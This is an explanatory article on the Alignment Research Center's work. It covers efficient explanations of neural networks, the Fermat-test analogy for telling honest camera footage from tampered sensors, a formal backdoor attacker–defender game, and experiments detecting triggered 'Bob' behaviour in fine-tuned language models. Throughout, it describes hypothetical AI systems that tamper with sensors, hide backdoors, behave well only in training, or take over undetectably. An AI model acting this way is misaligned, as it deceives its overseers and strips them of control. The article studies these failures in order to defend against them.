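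A "train and explain" version of the principle revives Christiano's conjecture about the time needed to find explanations. Under this version, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that builds the explanation by tracking the training as it happens, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, developers would pay twice as much, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

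The new version drops the 2022 requirement that someone be able to check an explanation against the finished model. Training might, for example, try many networks and keep an extremely unlucky one, in which case the explanation can only include the bare assertion that this happened. The guarantee is instead that estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. Winer also doubts that the finished weights are enough to work from. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and analyzing a network scrambled this way after training would fail.

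### Results on random networks

The main results so far concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each number in the result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input. Their method, a refinement of cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and tracks correlations and some higher-order statistics.

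They proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width (the number of neurons per layer). The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers.

The researchers tested networks 256 neurons wide with the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With two hidden layers, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four, by a factor of 10 to 100 or slightly more. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order statistics. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not seriously optimized the code for hardware.

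The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. The method still outperformed all the alternatives tested at probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

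ARC has similar results for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes methods competitive with sampling for three of them. One is random 3-SAT, where the task is to estimate how many true/false assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

These advances in estimation hardly test the conjecture about finding explanations. A network with random weights has no learned structure, so its explanation can be empty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

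The current method fails on trained networks because it keeps only the simplest statistics. The ones it drops are small in a random network, but training can make a few specific higher-order relations very important, and an explanation would have to specify which ones to track. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

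Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on one narrow kind of trained network, which has a single, very wide hidden layer and in which only the second layer of weights is trained. They believed they could build the explanation alongside training, but were still working on an efficient way to calculate the estimate from it. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structure. He added that continued failure on good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

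### Christiano's odds

In August 2026, *Returning to ARC* divided the plan into two bets. Christiano thought it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he put the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks at "less than 50-50". His main reason for optimism was the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent has found. The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians often took far longer to explain a pattern than to notice it, and the conjecture is about that difference in effort.

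He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behavior that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi had put the chance at roughly zero and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

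Christiano considers a 10% chance worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the summary of a November interview, reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If his own approach is failing, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out between early and mid-2027.

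## Can two mechanisms behind the same behavior always be told apart?

Even a complete explanation of a model that took little compute to find would not protect the diamond if no fast procedure could tell whether a given prediction came from a real diamond or from doctored footage. Christiano calls such a procedure a discriminator. In the Alignment Research Center post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he looks for a behavior with two clearly different mechanisms and no discriminator. His closest example comes from number theory.

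### A composite number that passes for prime

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime without factoring it. The test picks a random base a smaller than n, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if that remainder is a. Every prime passes with every base. The test is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring finds the remainder in few steps.

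Most composite numbers soon fail the test. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 15, not 2, so 15 is not prime. A slightly stricter version requires aⁿ⁻¹ to leave a remainder of 1 on division by n. In *Fermat's Test*, Conrad lists the results for 15, which passes this version with only four of the 14 possible bases.

But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes the Fermat test with every base. Fermat's little theorem states that if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So for each factor that does not divide a, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If a factor does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave remainder 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, it is a multiple of 561.

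Composite numbers that pass with every base are called Carmichael numbers. There are seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

Christiano's general criterion for n to pass the test with every base is that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p dividing n. This omits the condition that n has no repeated prime factor. For example, 9 meets his criterion because its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails the test with base 2 because 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9. *Primes*, a section of an online textbook, includes this condition in its statement of the result, which is known as Korselt's theorem.

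A prime meets the criterion trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it through a series of coincidences among its factors. The Fermat test gives the same result for these two mechanisms in Christiano's example.

The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the 1970s, can tell primes from Carmichael numbers such as 561. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. The test starts with aⁿ⁻¹ and repeatedly halves the exponent. For a prime, the first remainder other than 1 must be n − 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 also leaves remainder 1, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, and this could not happen if 561 were prime.

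The test can also find factors of Carmichael numbers, as Computational Complexity's *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025) points out. Here 67 − 1 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 shares the factor 17. Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite, according to the blog post *ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013). The chance that 20 random bases all fail to show this is therefore below one in a trillion.

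### From numbers to cameras

In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to a prediction that the cameras will show smiling faces. Primes correspond to actions that lead to happy people, and Carmichael numbers correspond to actions that tamper with the sensors. Someone who saw many random numbers pass the test might come up with the idea of a prime to explain why, and would rarely find an exception.

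A more specific search can change that. If an AI looks for a number that passes the test and also has some property P, and P is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, the AI looks for a multiple of 3 greater than 3. No such number is prime, so a search that checks enough bases will reject every candidate until it reaches 561. Similarly, a planner that needs smiling faces and some other result that is hard to get honestly could end up tampering.

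Christiano calls this an "extremely weird situation" because the predictor could not say whether the people are real even if it were trying to be honest. While "knowledge" remains so vague, he resists concluding that an AI isn't misaligned if it doesn't know it is tampering, since the AI would still be competently disempowering humanity.

One commenter argued that the problem is a lack of capability, since no AI could learn about some "etheric interference" that corrupts the sensors but never shows up in the training data. Christiano replied that an AI that can't predict the interference won't choose actions that exploit it. He was worried about an AI that uses what it learned in training to correctly predict good-looking footage, but whose calculation doesn't reveal whether the footage is genuine. Such an AI can try random actions until it predicts that one will produce good-looking footage.

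The commenter doubted that a realistic model could be so opaque, because a simulation that follows causes and effects should look different inside when there is tampering. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre and thought researchers should be able to settle whether one is possible.

### Existence and discovery

The post conflates two claims, which Benton separated in a comment listed in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*. The first is that a discriminator exists, meaning a fast algorithm that takes an input and outputs which mechanism the model uses on it. The second is that a fast algorithm can find the discriminator given only the model. For primality, good discriminators exist, but no known general method would produce one from the Fermat test.

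Christiano answered that discovery from the model alone is not plausible, because someone might have scrambled the model. He wanted a weaker claim, in which the method also receives a hint, or "advice", that is no harder to learn than the model. He reasoned that if gradient descent can find a scrambled circuit, it can find a way to unscramble it just as easily.

He had two reasons to believe that discriminators always exist. It would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does and yet be undetectable. He also knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known discriminator; primality comes closest, but it has good tests.

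On the other hand, a claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and Christiano had seen nothing like it before. Some calculations do show that a structure exists without exhibiting it. A determinant, for instance, can show that two groups can be paired up without showing who goes with whom. He also thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to recognize a counterexample, and people could always dismiss an awkward example by changing what counted as distinct.

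Discovering a better test looked even harder. The better primality tests resemble the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to turn it into one of them. They are also more complex, so they may be much harder to learn. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years without a robust alternative, and an automatic method would have to find one without using any facts about numbers.

Christiano saw the most promise in a randomized form of the AKS test, which does the Fermat calculation with a + X in place of a, where X is a symbol instead of a number. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once each coefficient is replaced by its remainder after division by n. For example, the middle coefficients of (1 + X)⁵ are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all divisible by 5. Those of (1 + X)⁴ are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not divisible by 4. To keep the expression short, the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r.

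The advice might then amount to pointing at parts of the Fermat test and adding "randomize these parts". If that takes fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the better test should be about as easy as finding the Fermat test, although one might still be harder to find by gradient descent than the other.

Overall, Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was enough to keep it as ARC's "plan A". In the comments he named three things he was trying to do:

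1. Find another good example of a behavior with two distinct mechanisms that are hard to tell apart.
2. Find a program that takes a model, an explanation of its mechanism and some advice shorter than the two together, and produces a discriminator. Given the Fermat test, it should produce a correct primality test.
3. Find a precise sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers do not involve distinct mechanisms, while honest and doctored footage do.

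Korselt's theorem gives some support to the third, since a single condition explains why both kinds of number pass. But tampering could be similar, since "the cameras agree because something made them agree" also covers both the honest case and the fake. A solution would have to show why the shared condition counts in one example but not in the other. Neither ARC's 2024 paper on backdoors nor Winer's 2026 account of its research contains a solution to the Fermat challenge.

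### What would fail without a discriminator

If no efficient procedure can recognize tampering, other approaches would fail along with the rule for flagging anomalies. ELK researchers try to design a training objective that rewards honest answers, but gradient descent could not learn an efficient procedure that doesn't exist, however well the objective would reward it. Interpretability helps when such a procedure exists but no training objective would select it. Without one, even someone who understood the whole model would have no practical way to tell which mechanism produced the behavior.

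Debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, has a slightly different problem. It relies on hypotheses that people can follow with AI help, but the best plans might come from an opaque predictor. Developers who avoided such predictors might get a weaker system instead of one that tampers. Christiano considered this a less bad failure, but a large enough gap in performance could be catastrophic unless developers coordinated.

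He concluded that any alignment method that works at every level of capability would need to use some further property of tampering. Even in fairly pessimistic worlds, though, he thought these problems might be manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

The post mentions four fallbacks but describes only three. One is to make tampering harder than the intended task by using many redundant sensors and studying how each could fail. Another is to be very conservative and reject any plan whose recorded actions and observations might involve tampering. A commenter suggested hiding a security tag inside the diamond. The tag would continuously prove its identity cryptographically, so a thief would have to extract its secret between two video frames.

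Christiano had two worries about this fallback. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data center, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite the data. He was also frightened by the idea of a world where the most capable AIs "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them.

A more modest aim is to harden the sensors until nothing can fool them by accident. Tampering would then succeed only if a system deliberately looked for ways to do it, and that system might be able to tell tampering from honest work even if the predictor cannot. Christiano saw this last step as the main obstacle, because a system that proposes plans might also succeed without telling the two apart. But he could not easily adapt the primality example to show this, which suggested to him that the step might be a different kind of problem.

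The remaining fallback is to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, design methods that work whenever it knows, and check that it does know. Being prime is more like a raw fact than a situation with interesting internal parts, so an AI with a detailed mechanical understanding of the people on camera might never face a case like the Fermat test. This has much in common with the commenter's point about causal simulations, and it seems the most natural reason to expect the analogy to fail. Christiano called it a vague catch-all.

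### A game about backdoors

Later theoretical work made a related question precise. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game between an attacker and a defender, using a fixed class of functions with yes/no outputs:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
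3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

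With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender's best achievable confidence is 1 minus a quantity proportional to ε times the VC dimension, but it is never less than one half. The defender is therefore nearly certain to win only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

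Christiano and colleagues proved that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, a defender can also protect that class in polynomial time. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defense takes about as long as evaluating one tree, which is faster than any learning algorithm. The defense uses only how the tree handles the input in question, so it is a small working example of a discriminator based on mechanism.

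Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against every attacker who uses polynomial-size circuits. Whether circuits of only logarithmic depth are defendable is an open question in the paper.

The negative result is about finding discriminators, and does not show that particular backdoors lack them. Anyone who already knows the trigger can recognize it by simple comparison, and a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored circuit could easily detect the trigger. The theorem supports what Christiano had conceded to Benton about obfuscated models, but does not settle his version with advice.

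In the paper, Christiano and colleagues used backdoors as an analogy for an AI that cooperates in training and misbehaves when it notices that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because such an AI's misbehavior need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. They also distrusted defenses that learn a cleaner copy of the model, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive AI. They put more hope in mechanistic defenses but had few examples of them.

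A detector that looks for rare events at individual gates can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that gives the wrong answer on a single input, although each of its gates receives every combination of input values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula before running the detector might expose the backdoor.

### Detecting Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the idea on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" one. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

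The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with twelve new names of each kind. An earlier version with fixed names was easier, probably because detectors could recognize "Alice".

The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among detectors trained only on the trusted examples, the best average across datasets was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Average scores on the arithmetic datasets were between 0.86 and 0.97. On the sentiment dataset they were 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, even though both models had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama never properly learned the faulty behavior on three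 datasets, so some of its poor results are weak evidence about detection.

The most relevant cases are those where Alice and Bob give the same answer, because the mechanisms can't be told apart from the output alone. The best detector for Mistral scored 0.86 on these cases and 0.84 where the answers differed, so the models' internals contain usable information about how they reached an answer. But part of that information may just be the kind of name in the prompt.

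Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. These detectors look for statistical outliers without using an explanation of the model's behavior, so the experiments test a simple substitute for ARC's method. The results show that this substitute is too unreliable for high-stakes use.

### Watching the model learn

Obfuscation is one reason ARC now plans to build explanations during training. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that access to the whole training process might give a defender enough information to find a trigger. Winer writes on ARC's site that every new fact the model learns should also go into the explanation.

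Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows about the damage. A plan to use the chemicals would look good to human overseers, but an estimator that had learned the same fact during training should give the plan a higher probability of catastrophe. Winer thinks ARC can probably extract all such facts during training. He considers it loosely correct to describe this as training a second, inherently honest model.

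A good estimator might also make it less necessary to distinguish mechanisms directly. In a reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said one could use it to estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would leave nothing for investigators to notice.

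One could cover that case by asking what a big investigation would find if people shut down all AI at the most damning moment. Christiano thought answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants but would still be "far from bulletproof".
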